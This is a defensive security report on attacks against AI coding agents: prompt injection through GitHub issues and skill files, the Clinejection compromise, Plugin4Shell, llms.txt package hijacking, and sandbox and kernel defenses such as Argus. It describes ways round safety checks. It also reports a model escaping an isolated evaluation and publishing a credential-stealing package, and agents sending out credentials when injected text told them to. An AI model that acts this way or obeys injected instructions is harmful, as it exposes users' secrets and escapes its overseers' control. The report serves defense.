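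Some steps need credentials. The runner usually gets a token for the repository that lets it read the code and may also let it make changes. A release job needs a credential for the registry that distributes the software, such as npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. A job that includes an agent needs a key for the model. Maintainers store these credentials with GitHub as secrets, and each workflow specifies which ones its jobs receive.

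Popular projects get a lot of issues, so some maintainers use an agent for triage (labelling new issues, looking for duplicates and perhaps writing a first reply). A triage agent has to read text from strangers, because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects. The bug-fixing assistant that the IBM team tested waited for the repository's owner to tag an issue, but a triage agent can start as soon as someone posts one. Nobody is there to answer permission prompts, so the maintainers or the agent's vendor must decide in advance what it may do.

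### Novee's attacks on three vendors' repositories

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on workflows that used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with the default configuration, so the vendors could not blame careless users.

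The table includes both flaws in Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, which credits Novee and another company, Pillar Security.

| Product | Assumption that failed | What an attacker could gain | Did the model have to follow injected text? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command that passes the safety checks is harmless | Code execution on the runner | Yes | Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line |
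| Claude Code | Commands that only read files need no approval | The workflow's secrets | Yes | Anthropic patched it |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | Every page on an approved website is safe to contact | A hidden way to send data out | Yes | Version 2.1.163 |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | A project folder is trustworthy when no user is present | Code execution on the host, before the sandbox starts | No | Version 0.39.1 requires explicit trust |
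| Gemini CLI, same advisory | A list of allowed commands still applies when approval is automatic | Code execution and access to secrets | Yes | Version 0.39.1 enforces the list |
| Codex | Instructions left in a shared workspace are trustworthy | Control of a second agent with more privileges | Yes | OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs |

Only CVE-2026-12537 was purely a harness flaw. The others needed an initial prompt injection, but in each case a mistake in the surrounding software determined how much the attacker gained.

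Meged found the three flaws in Claude Code in succession, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first got past 23 checks for command injection because the checker and the program that received the command interpreted the same text differently.

CVE-2026-54316 covers only the last of the three, although Underhill (2026), *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, mentions it alongside remote code execution and credential theft. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), describes a data leak. Claude Code let its agent contact any page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, without asking the user and regardless of the user's tool restrictions. An attacker who could already inject text could use those requests to send out whatever the agent could read. The record gives the leak a medium score of 6.0, which does not cover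 the earlier code execution, and lists no known exploitation. Anthropic thanks Novee in its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), and notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix.

In June, Microsoft (2026) similarly reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action, a ready-made component for running the agent in a workflow, could expose the workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content.

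Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, published on 24 April and reproduced in GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), gives two flaws a single severity score of 10.

One flaw was that Gemini CLI, when running in headless mode (without a user present), automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. If a workflow reviewed a stranger's proposed change, that folder could contain the stranger's settings. Novee's April report, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), described command execution on the host "before the agent’s sandbox even initialized". This resembles the Claude Code flaw in which a project could approve its own MCP servers, except that there was no user who might have noticed.

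Google recommended that maintainers limit the agent to a few safe commands, but because of the other flaw, Gemini CLI did not enforce those limits in the mode that approves every tool call automatically. Text in an issue could then lead the agent to run other commands.

Witts and Underhill both attribute the score of 10 to an attack in which the agent obtained secrets that Google had tried to hide from it. Google's documents are more specific, and the later CVE record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes only the folder flaw and gives it a 10 by itself. The highest score in Novee's research therefore belongs most clearly to the folder flaw, which didn't involve persuading a model.

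According to HackRead's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* (2026), Pillar Security first reported the vulnerability on 16 April and demonstrated the full attack on Gemini CLI's own repository four days later. The attack started with a GitHub issue. The researchers then used stolen credentials to trigger other jobs and eventually gain permission to change Gemini CLI's source code.

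Google's fix leaves some work to maintainers. They can turn on a setting that marks the folder as trusted if their workflows handle only trusted contributions, but those who accept contributions from strangers should follow Google's hardening guidance first. The setting only records the decision to trust the folder and doesn't make it any safer, so a maintainer who turns it on just to get a broken workflow running again will lose much of the fix's benefit.

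OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issues in its own repository. The workflow ran the agent twice in the same workspace, so an attacker's issue could lead the first run to write instructions into a file that the second run then loaded as trusted. OpenAI's repository is now patched, and Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. But much of OpenAI's response was to reorganise its own workflow and document the file as an untrusted input. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

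SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, but does not explain how Novee counted them. The figure suggests that the vendors' mistakes were not unusual. It doesn't show how many of those repositories held valuable credentials, how many remained exploitable after the patches, or whether anyone attacked them. It also excludes private repositories.

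### Clinejection: from an issue title to an altered package

Novee's attacks were demonstrations, but in February 2026 an unknown person published an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, after a triage agent had left the project's release credentials exposed. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who first reported the weakness, named it Clinejection.

- **21 December 2025:** Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude triaged new issues. As Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges, any GitHub user could trigger it, and the agent could run commands.
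- **1 January 2026:** Khan privately reported that instructions in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes three further attempts to reach the company, which produced nothing but a ticket number.
- **28 January:** Someone else opened an issue of this kind on Cline's repository, according to Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, who recovered it from a public archive.
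- **31 January to 3 February:** Cline's nightly release jobs failed in ways that Khan later recognised as signs of a tampered cache.
- **9 February:** Khan published the findings. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.
- **10 February:** An anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.
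- **17 February:** Someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, altered so that installing it also installed OpenClaw. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

The triage job did not have the release credentials. Its only secrets were the key for the model and a repository token that could read the code and write to issues. But GitHub gave the triage workflow access to the same pipeline cache as the nightly release workflow, although triage didn't need a cache. Workflows keep downloaded components there so that later runs can start faster. Code running in the triage job could therefore replace the stored components, and the release job would later load the replacements while it had the publishing credentials.

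The credentials for Cline's nightly test releases could also publish the versions that ordinary users install, because the two registries for Cline's editor extension tied credentials to the publisher, and npm tied them to the package.

According to Bargury's dates, the attacker's issue came 12 days before Khan's disclosure post. The disclosure and the attack are easy to confuse because the altered package appeared eight days after the post. Bargury thinks the attacker found Khan's earlier tests, which were in a publicly visible copy of Cline's repository. Khan could have been more careful about where to test, but Cline had more than five weeks to act on a private report. The link between the January issue and the stolen token is inferred, although the cache failures a few days after the issue support it. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious route but could not confirm that the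 attacker had used it.

### How many machines were affected?

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity recorded about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. By March, LWN had passed on a headline that presented this figure as a count of computers, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). One computer can download a package several times, and automated builds and copying services also download packages, so the number of affected machines is unknown and probably lower than 4,000.

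The harm to those machines was also smaller than the headline suggests. Likhith warned that OpenClaw would give an attacker a lasting foothold because its gateway keeps running in the background. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact low because the altered package neither installed the gateway as a background service nor started it. Plate's assessment is more convincing because it is based on what this package did, whereas Likhith was mostly describing what OpenClaw can do once it is running.

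The attacker could have chosen something much worse. A registry accepts a new version from anyone with a valid credential, and package managers then deliver it to users as the project's own work. As with the package that Cursor installed in NVIDIA's test, installation alone can run the attacker's code, even if the user never runs an agent or reads a hostile issue. Some of these installations happen in other projects' build pipelines, which may have publishing credentials that the attacker could steal too.

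Khan was most worried about Cline's extension for code editors. The company said it had five million installs, and many editors update it automatically. Until Cline replaced the extension's credentials on 9 February, nothing in the pipeline would have prevented a malicious version. Cline's later audit found no unauthorised versions.

Khan points out that prompt injection, cache tampering and credential theft were all known techniques. Attackers previously had to get code into a project or compromise a maintainer, in most cases, to enter its pipeline, but with Cline's triage agent they needed only an issue title. Cline concluded that giving a model command-line access in a job that reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

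### Separating public text from release credentials

It is safest to give no secrets to a job that reads public text. This is hard to achieve fully because the agent needs access to a model and its labels or replies must reach GitHub. A project can come close by having the agent return only a proposed label, which a second job, made of ordinary code, checks against the project's list and applies. The project should use the model's key for nothing else, so that a thief gains little and the maintainers can easily revoke it.

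Read-only tokens prevent a misled agent from changing the repository directly, but Cline's triage job already had read-only access to the code, and the attack got around this through the cache. Separating the reading job from the releasing job only works if the reading job cannot write anything that the releasing job will load. Cline's two workflows shared a cache, and OpenAI's two Codex runs shared a workspace. Cline has removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, as Khan recommended. This will add only a few minutes to each release build.

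Khan also recommended limiting a triage agent to reading files and making the few GitHub requests it needs. Cline removed its triage agents and says any future ones will have no command-line access. Denying that access greatly reduces what injected text can do, but CVE-2026-54316 shows that an agent can leak secrets without running a command if it can read them and contact an outside site. Pillar Security advises treating agents as "privileged code execution, not just assistants", as quoted by HackRead.

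Maintainers can also stop keeping permanent publishing tokens. Under trusted publishing, the registry accepts a release from a particular workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential. According to Likhith, Cline's earlier releases had used this method, but the registry still accepted the old token. Plate therefore advises maintainers to disable publication through traditional tokens, which Cline has now done. Cline also tests that revoked credentials no longer work instead of relying on a management page, which did not show the exposed token in February.

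Trusted publishing also helps outsiders detect a fake release. StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it lacked the signed record of origin that earlier versions had. But if an attacker gets altered components into the release job, the resulting package will carry a genuine record, so trusted publishing does not make it safe to share a cache.

People who install the software can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. StepSecurity sells a check that by default rejects npm packages less than two days old, which would have blocked the altered Cline release. But the check also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

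## Plugins, documentation and downloads that agents trust

The altered version of Cline reached users through a registry they had good reason to trust. Coding agents now also have their own supply chain. Users install add-ons for them, websites publish documentation for them to read, and downloaded projects include files with instructions for them. Some of this material is code, but much of it is ordinary prose that an agent may act on.

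### What plugins and skills contain

A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A plugin packages skills and MCP server settings so that users can install them together. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published a shared plugin format on 6 August 2026. A shared format lets developers, including malicious ones, use the same plugin across agents without rewriting it for each.

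Because a plugin runs with the agent's permissions, a malicious one needs no further flaw to run code on the machine.

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous differ widely. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13.4% of the skills examined had at least one critical issue. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed only 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious, more than half of them from a single attacker. Snyk's critical issues include exposed secrets, which are often just carelessness, while the later count includes only skills that researchers could confirm were malicious, so it probably misses some.

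In a real campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers placed large numbers of skills on a marketplace. The skills contained instructions for agents to fetch and run a program that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

An August study by Yang and colleagues tested how often agents follow such files. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports that the study's 2,826 adversarial skills succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% of the time on Qwen Code, another command-line agent. These rates apply once an agent has loaded a malicious skill and don't measure how often users install one.

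### Plugin4Shell: a pin that the agents did not check

A harmless skill can also become harmful after someone reviews it. AIR Security, a company that sells tools for vetting agent add-ons, says it found 925 skills in use that an outsider could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them. It counted 134,000 affected agents.

Pinning is supposed to prevent this. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where the agent can download each plugin. The catalogue can also pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the plugin's code. Someone reviews that snapshot, and every user should then get the same files, even if the plugin's owner later changes the repository.

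On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents did not provide this guarantee. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each requested the pinned snapshot but never verified that the files they received matched the hash. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a normal pinned installation. The agents needed to compare the files with the pin and stop if they did not match, which Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes as a one-line fix.

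The attacker needed control of the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen maintainer account and a repository that has changed hands as possible routes. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its reviewers were careful. The marketplace could not fully fix the flaw, because the agent interprets the pin on the user's machine.

AIR calls the result zero-click remote code execution. That is accurate for users who already have the attacker's plugin because, as Trent explains, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. Users who had never installed the plugin were not exposed. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" therefore reflects how many people use the products, and any one attacker could have reached far fewer of them.

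AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier work on hijacked skills. Plugin4Shell was new because a single mistake in the harness, with no involvement from the model, undermined the usual defence against hijacking, and because four companies had made that mistake independently.

| Product | Fix | Status |
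|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

Trent's late-October account gives Copilot's status only as of the disclosure, so Copilot users should not rely on a pin alone until Copilot's maker announces a fix. Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI. It had moved consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June.

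The fixes were also easy to miss. Digital Matters found that the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover dropped connections, scrolling and loading speed, but not the pin check. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Many companies decide what to update by checking their software against CVE lists, which would not have flagged an old version of either patched product.

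### llms.txt: honest documentation that names the wrong package

Plugin4Shell required the attacker to control something the user had chosen to install. Research by the security group Pandex, which news outlets covered in late August and early September 2026, showed that an agent may also install a stranger's software because a legitimate website recommends it.

The recommendation was in a file called llms.txt. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024 for websites to give information to language models, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). The file contains a short summary of the site and links to its important pages. On a software company's site, it may also include installation instructions so that an agent doesn't have to read the full documentation.

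Pandex examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that it found 8,265 files there. On 120 sites, fewer than 2% of the total, the files named software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Some packages had been withdrawn or renamed, and some names were misspelt. Anyone could register such a name, and an agent following the files' instructions would then install whatever the new owner put there.

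The researchers registered some of these names and published Python and JavaScript packages under them that only contacted Pandex's server to show that they had run. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that a contact from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour and that a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Claude, Codex and Hermes, whose vendors did not comment.

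News coverage tends to confuse the companies that published the faulty files with the companies whose agents acted on them. Pandex put the packages online and waited to see who installed them, so it did not choose the second group in advance. The result is more realistic than a laboratory test because the agents were doing their owners' ordinary work. But it provides no success rate, since nobody knows how many agents read the same instructions and did not install anything.

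A message to an outside server also reveals little about what an attacker could have taken. It proves that the code ran somewhere with internet access, but that might have been a developer's laptop full of credentials or an isolated machine with nothing on it. Pandex could have found out by making its packages collect more data, but that would have meant searching other companies' computers without permission.

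Most llms.txt files probably pose no such danger because nothing reads them. *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, found that 97% of the files were never read. But the exceptions matter more than that figure suggests. Google's John Mueller describes the file as a temporary aid for AI coding tools that read developer documentation, and those tools are the agents most likely to have the ability to install software.

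Pandex's result differs from the usual description of prompt injection because nobody had planted hostile text. The website's owner wrote the instructions in good faith, the user presumably wanted the software, and the agent did what it was asked. Training a model to recognise manipulation would not help much, because the page contained none. A person who copied the command from the page would have made the same mistake, though they might have noticed that the package was an hour old and had no other users.

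Tom's Hardware reports that Pandex also found one case in which somebody had already used this method to distribute real malware.

An agent has also exploited this kind of gap. According to Trent, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet during a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. Setup instructions in the fictional test environment mentioned a Python package that did not exist. The model created it, added code to steal credentials and published it on PyPI, apparently assuming that PyPI was part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Some machines run new packages automatically to inspect them, so Pandex's four-minute response is not by itself evidence that an agent was following documentation.

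### Instruction files that arrive with a download

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents standing instructions, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. When a developer downloads someone else's project, its AGENTS.md has the same name and format as the developer's own but contains a stranger's instructions.

OpenAI labelled this file an untrusted input after Novee's attack on Codex, as eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports. The label is correct but awkward to apply, because the file is meant to give the agent instructions. An agent that ignored it would often build the project incorrectly, but following it means accepting instructions from whoever last edited it. A reasonable compromise is to let the file affect how the agent does the user's task, but not let it widen the agent's permissions or add new tasks.

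A hostile instruction file in a piece of malware shows that someone hoped to influence agents. To establish that an agent obeyed, investigators would need a record of the agent reading the file and then taking the action it described. For example, Common Crawl's survey found a few prompt injections among 584,107 llms.txt files, which is good evidence that people have attempted these attacks but not that any agent was compromised.

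Attackers can avoid this uncertainty by targeting the agent's settings instead of its instructions. Trent reports that self-spreading malware from the Shai-Hulud family adds startup commands to the settings files of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, so it runs without involving a model. Uninstalling the malicious package does not remove these commands because the settings files are stored outside it.

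A Shai-Hulud worm also appeared in an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active coding-assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package. Once installed, the package stole GitHub credentials and source code. The attacker then released the worm, which spread across roughly 100 of the provider's internal repositories and poisoned one of the provider's own packages. Trent treats this as a case of the agent turning a recommendation into an installation, but the facts given don't establish whether the agent or a developer installed the package, so the agent may only have recommended it.

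### What signatures and pins can verify

Attackers abused trusted distribution channels long before agents existed, and still do. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) describes a June attack on ShapedPlugin, a company that makes add-ons for WordPress websites. Attackers broke into its build and distribution systems and added a backdoor to paid plugins, which customers with genuine licences then installed as official updates.

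Software distributors use two main checks against tampering. A checksum, like a commit hash, shows whether a file is identical to the expected one. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key authorised the release, as WPManageNinja's *Signed Plugin Updates in WordPress* explains. Like the signed records of trusted publishing, these checks don't show that the contents are safe. If someone adds a backdoor before the release is signed, the signature will still be valid.

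The old methods fully solve Plugin4Shell, because the hash already identified the right code and the agents only had to check it. They would help less with llms.txt. If the documentation gave a package's expected hash as well as its name, a stranger's replacement would fail the check, but a misspelt name has no correct hash to publish. A signature would help only if the agent already knew whose signature to expect, because the package's new owner can also sign it validly.

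Both methods can prove that a skill's text is exactly what its author wrote, just as they can for code. It is harder to decide whether that text is safe to approve. Reviewers can miss problems in ordinary code, but the code does the same thing on every machine under the same conditions. The effect of a written instruction depends on the model that processes it. In the Yang study, the same malicious skills succeeded over 20 percentage points more often on one agent than on the other. If a reviewer tests a skill on one model and then pins it, the text will stay the same, but its effect may change when the vendor updates the model.

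Security scanners look for code that resembles known malware, and Trent notes that they often miss instructions written in prose. In the ClawHavoc campaign, the reviewed text included instructions for the agent to fetch the password stealer, but not the stealer itself. Pinning such a skill would keep its text from changing, but the attacker could still change the program it pointed to at any time.

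Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a shift from components chosen when software is built to ones an agent picks up while running. Developers can check a conventional program's list of components before release, but when an agent chooses a web page or package halfway through a task, nobody can review that choice beforehand.

Companies can still control some of the points where outside material enters. Digital Matters recommends restricting who may add plugin sources and tracking which repositories the pins refer to. Trent recommends sending all package installations through an internal server that provides only approved packages. This would have blocked Pandex's packages regardless of which document had named them. A waiting period like the one StepSecurity sells would have stopped them only at first, since faulty documentation can go uncorrected for much longer than two days.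 With the internal server, however, developers have to wait for somebody to approve each new package they need.

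## Confining the agent: sandboxes, separate accounts and restricted networks

Approved package lists and waiting periods make it less likely that hostile material reaches an agent. When some gets through, the operating system can limit the damage. A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact a server or start another program. It requests each of these actions through a system call, which the kernel can deny regardless of the model's input or its reason for issuing the command. Any programs that the command starts inherit the same limits.

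### What each kind of limit stops

The main mechanisms each remove a different part of the access that an agent's commands would otherwise inherit.

| Mechanism | What it stops | What stays reachable |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Reading or changing files outside permitted folders | Everything in those folders, and the network |
| Network limits | Contact with servers that nobody has approved | Anything an approved server allows, such as uploads |
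| System-call filters | Use of kernel functions the agent doesn't need | Every file and server available through the permitted functions |
| Separate user account | Access to other users' private files | Files open to all users, the network and usually localhost |
| Container | Access to the host's other files and processes | Shared folders, credentials passed in, and the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel | Shared folders, credentials passed in and any permitted network |

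A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own kernel. But *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a small virtual machine for coding agents, points out that protecting the host is separate from protecting the data inside the sandbox. If a developer shares a folder of customer records with a virtual machine and leaves its network access unrestricted, hostile code can send the records out without compromising the host.

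### Why Codex creates two Windows accounts

macOS and Linux come with or can easily add tools for starting a command with reduced privileges (Seatbelt and bubblewrap, respectively). Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that OpenAI found nothing suitable on Windows. The native app sandbox expects a program to know in advance what it will need, which a coding agent doesn't. A disposable virtual machine would have cut the agent off from the developer's actual files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include one.

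OpenAI's first version ran the agent's commands under the developer's own account but restricted what they could write. To block network access, it changed settings that most programs check before connecting, which hostile code could ignore. Windows Firewall would have been harder to bypass, but its rules apply to a user or a program, so they could not distinguish the agent from the developer when both used the same account and ran the same programs.

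Codex therefore now creates two extra accounts. It runs offline commands under one, for which the firewall blocks all outgoing connections, and commands with network access under the other. Setting this up requires administrator rights. Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's files, but OpenAI wanted Codex to read whatever the developer can, so the setup program gives the new accounts read access to the developer's folders. The accounts make the network limit enforceable, but this read access removes much of the privacy that a separate account would otherwise provide.

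### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose an agent fetches a malicious package from PyPI while fixing a failing test for a developer. The agent has to edit the project and may need to fetch a package, but it doesn't need the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

If the sandbox only blocks writes outside the project, the package's code can read the keys and send them anywhere. If it only restricts the network, the code can't send the keys to an unapproved server, but it can change a file that the developer's terminal runs at startup. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox with unrestricted network access. Anthropic argues for using both limits for these reasons, and NVIDIA lists both as mandatory controls.

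A sensible policy for this agent would let it write only to the project and a temporary folder, hide the keys, and allow connections only to PyPI.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal test in which such a policy would have mattered. In February, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. The company concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented this.

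An agent that can reach only approved destinations can still leak data. The network rules for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to permit Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could supply an attacker's account key and lead the agent to upload the user's other files to that account. The rules allowed the upload because they checked only the destination. Anthropic now rejects requests to its servers unless they carry the session's own credential. It recommends treating approval of a domain as permission for everything that domain can do.

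Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment is safer still. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version first runs a setup phase that can use the network and any stored secrets to install the project's packages. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. This protects the secrets from a misled agent but not from a malicious package that the project already lists, because the installer runs while the secrets are still available. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes another approach for Claude Code's cloud version, in which a program outside the sandbox holds the developer's GitHub credential and adds it only to requests it has checked.

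### Claude Code and Codex compared

Both products also have a sandbox for commands on the developer's own machine. The vendors' documentation describes them as follows.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Files that commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace and temporary folders |
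| Protected files within those folders | Claude Code's settings, terminal startup files, editor settings, and Git's hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |
| Network | Through a filter whose list of approved sites starts empty | Off |
| Outside the command sandbox | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, and excluded or approved commands | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and computer use, and approved commands |
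| Native Windows | No sandbox | Supported |

The most important difference is whether the sandbox is on by default. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, also classes Claude Code's sandbox as opt-in. In an ordinary Claude Code session, therefore, commands run with the developer's full permissions, and auto mode's classifier is the main check on them. Anthropic describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". An ordinary Codex session runs under operating-system limits from the start, which is better for a developer who never changes the settings.

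The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox cannot start. Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or employer has chosen a stricter setting. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy.

Neither product hides credentials by default. Both let users block reads of particular files, and Claude Code can also "mask" a credential. A command then receives only a placeholder, and the network filter substitutes the real value in requests to sites the user has named. However, the user has to list each credential, and on macOS Claude Code blocks access to a masked file altogether.

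Both vendors protect certain project files because a command that edited them could widen the agent's permissions, as happened in Amp. Anthropic's list is longer and includes hooks and MCP settings, which Claude Code later uses to start programs outside the sandbox.

When a command in Claude Code needs to reach a new site, the user decides whether to allow the connection. In auto mode, the agent lists the sites along with the command, and the classifier reviews them together. Approval covers only that command. In Codex, the user can approve individual commands that need the network or turn on network access in the settings. Turning it on allows connections to any server unless the user also turns on a separate filter with a list of domains, so a user could easily grant far more access than a package download needs.

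Local MCP servers run outside both command sandboxes, so a malicious plugin that includes one would escape these limits. To confine everything, a developer has to run the whole product inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic says its command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work.

Both products can also run a command outside the sandbox after a user or reviewing model approves it, so a mistaken approval removes the protection for that command. Claude Code has a setting that forbids such exceptions when a command fails inside the sandbox.

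### Files that trusted programs use later

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports weaknesses in several coding agents where trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on files that the agent had written inside it. As with Semantic Kernel's exposed file-transfer tool, the sandbox could work correctly while a program outside it carried out the harmful step.

Developers should treat what an agent writes as untrusted input, even after the session ends. OpenAI advises particular care with scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks, since other tools may run them later with full access. The project's tests need the same care. If an agent edits a test inside a sandbox and the developer then runs it in an ordinary terminal, the sandbox no longer limits what the test can do. Developers can review the changes first, or run the tests under the same limits as the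 agent.

### Argus: permissions taken from the user's request

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex apply much the same rules to every task. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a system that adjusts the rules to what the user asked for, somewhat as Chrome's origin sets do for websites. Argus uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small, checked programs to kernel events. Argus needs no changes to the agent or the model.

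1. **Capture the request.** Argus records what the user typed. It never accepts text from a web page or a tool as a source of permission.
2. **Derive permissions.** A language model lists the files and sites that the request names. A named file can be read, but the agent may change or delete it only if the user's own words ask for that. The agent can also edit its working folder and contact sites that an administrator has approved, such as PyPI.
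3. **Pause risky operations.** Most file reads and edits within the project proceed immediately. Argus holds network connections, changes outside the project and deletions of existing files until it finds a permission for them.
4. **Review the rest.** If no permission matches, a separate language model judges whether the operation fits the request. It sees a record of the operation and must approve with at least 70% confidence.
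5. **Stop only the offending command.** The agent sees that the command failed and can try another way. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

Argus also tracks which processes have read sensitive files. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent can edit the project and download from PyPI. Injected text leads one command to read a cloud credential and pass it to a second command for upload. Argus kills the second command, and the repair continues.

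To test this, Kashyap and colleagues built 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, in which an agent ran real commands on a Linux machine. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. They judged success by checking for a specific trace, such as a file the attack was meant to create, not by whether Argus raised an alarm.

| Model | Attacks succeeding without Argus | With Argus | Tasks completed without Argus | With Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
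|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100% | 98.4% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 27.9% |

The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 is probably too low. The paper's detailed results suggest that this figure includes 15 attempts to shut down Argus, all blocked, which the other attack figures leave out. Without them, it would be about 44%.

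Even so, the reduction is large, and the agents still finished nearly all their tasks. On GPT-5.1, Argus blocked 61.1% of attacks, and the agent completed 98.2% of its tasks. With CaMeL, the design that partly inspired Chrome's critic, those figures were 54.8% and 77.0%.

Argus did best against attacks that looked different from normal work, such as running an attacker's command or stealing credentials. It did much worse when the hostile text was in an ordinary file, search result or web page and the attack used the same operations as the task. For every model except Opus 4.7, between 20% and 46.7% of those attacks failed. In a test of six attacks aimed at Argus's own permission rules, Argus did not lower the success rate on three of the four models. Six attacks are too few to be conclusive, but real attackers would study the rules too.

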